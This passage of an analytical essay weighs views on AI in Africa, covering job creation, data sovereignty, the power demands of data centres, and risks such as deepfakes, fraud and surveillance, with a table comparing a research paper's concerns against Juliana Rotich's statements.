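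One success doesn't show how many others could follow. Labelling can employ large numbers of people without advanced training, whereas a company that builds models needs a few specialists. A country could therefore gain better jobs but have fewer jobs overall. Kallot's plan addresses the complaint about wasted talent, but it does much less to relieve the shortage of jobs that Rotich described.

### Who owns the computers and the data

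Rotich touched on foreign dependence in August 2023, when she noted where most AI tools are made and praised "locally inspired" solutions. Such solutions need not be locally owned. A Californian company could design a tool with Kenyan farmers but keep both the model and the farmers' data.

In the 2013 talk, she spoke about relying on foreign hardware suppliers, describing the BRCK team as "mules" who carried components from the United States to Kenya. She has made no known statement of her own on data sovereignty.

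Segun and colleagues go much further, arguing that Africa has "every historical and policy reason" to focus on sovereignty. They note that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres in Africa, and that Microsoft and its partner G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024. Kallot's measure has a weakness here, because a Huawei data centre in Nairobi would raise Africa's share of world capacity but leave the continent just as dependent on a foreign owner.

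Kallot favours compact models for local tasks over a race to build the largest. Her company, Amini, is helping the government of Barbados set up a research centre with a "microdata center" that runs on renewable energy. This approach is more realistic than copying American data centres, though Amini stands to earn money from it. But small models generally do worse on difficult problems, so a hospital or ministry might still need a foreign system for its hardest work.

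Electricity use is the most serious objection to local control. Maxwell Gomera of the UN Development Programme wrote in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (2025) that one mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, power that could go to villages, hospitals and small firms. He did not say what kind of home he meant, and the comparison depends on it. If each home draws 1.2 kilowatts on average, roughly the American figure, the data centre uses 60 megawatts. That would supply 500,000 households that use a tenth as much, and many African households use even less.

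Gomera nevertheless supports data sovereignty. He wants protected zones where African companies can store data locally and still compete internationally. His example is a Rwandan financial start-up that cannot access its own customer data because the servers are in Kenya or South Africa. African ownership of the servers would not solve this problem, because the data would still be in another country.

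Controlling data can also cost much less than owning computers. A health ministry could require a foreign software supplier to return patients' records in a usable form and to ask permission before training AI on them. That would take a good contract and a regulator able to enforce it, but no new power station. But Segun and colleagues report that many African states struggle to enforce their data protection laws.

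Giving a government more control does not always give its citizens more control. Segun and colleagues describe how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts, and how Ugandan activists objected to police use of facial recognition. Ushahidi began during a government ban on live news coverage. A server abroad may be safer than one at home for a witness to police violence. This is a good reason to give communities rights over their data that bind their own governments as well as foreign companies.

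### Deepfakes, fraud and other dangers

Segun and colleagues cover many more dangers than Rotich has discussed. Rachel Adams, who was on the Dakar panel with Rotich in 2023, co-wrote the paper. The table compares the paper's main concerns with Rotich's nearest known statements.

| Danger | Example from Segun and colleagues | Rotich's nearest known statement | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Face-analysis software had error rates of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men | Data from poorer regions are often incomplete or inaccurate (2023) | Yes |
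| Foreign dependence | Chinese and American companies are expanding cloud services in Africa | Developers in richer countries make most AI tools (2023) | Yes |
| Election deepfakes and disinformation | A Ghanaian group used ChatGPT to write comments during a presidential election | Phones and the internet helped to spread mob violence (2008) | No |
| Surveillance | Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them track down 836 suspects | Companies and governments could trace people who sent text messages (2008) | No |
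| Labour disruption | MTN's chatbot handles customers' queries | Africa is not creating jobs fast enough (2019) | No |
| Fraud | Ghanaian criminals use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile money scams | None | – |
| Abuse of women and girls | People use AI to make fake intimate images | None | – |
| Military use | Armed groups could hijack AI-enabled weapons | None | – |
| Environmental harm | Data centres use scarce water, and old hardware becomes toxic waste | None | – |

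Her 2008 case study with Goldstein is still useful for thinking about deepfakes. In Kenya's election crisis, people wrote the hateful messages and passed them on themselves. AI makes such messages easier to produce and can add a convincing fake voice, but they still cause harm by spreading between people who trust each other. Peace messages and moderators could therefore still help, although they were not enough in 2008.

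The evidence on AI in African elections is uneven. Segun and colleagues say that AI-altered audio and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya in 2022, but they cite a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. The evidence from Ghana is stronger because OpenAI identified the accounts and banned them. Neither case shows that AI changed how anyone voted.

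Only 26.8% of the states in the paper's data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Segun and colleagues propose five measures, including an African AI safety institute, public education about AI and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. All five would compete for money with the clinics and power lines that Gomera worries about. The language tests look like the best place to start, because they would cost far less than a data centre and officials could use them to check both foreign and African systems.
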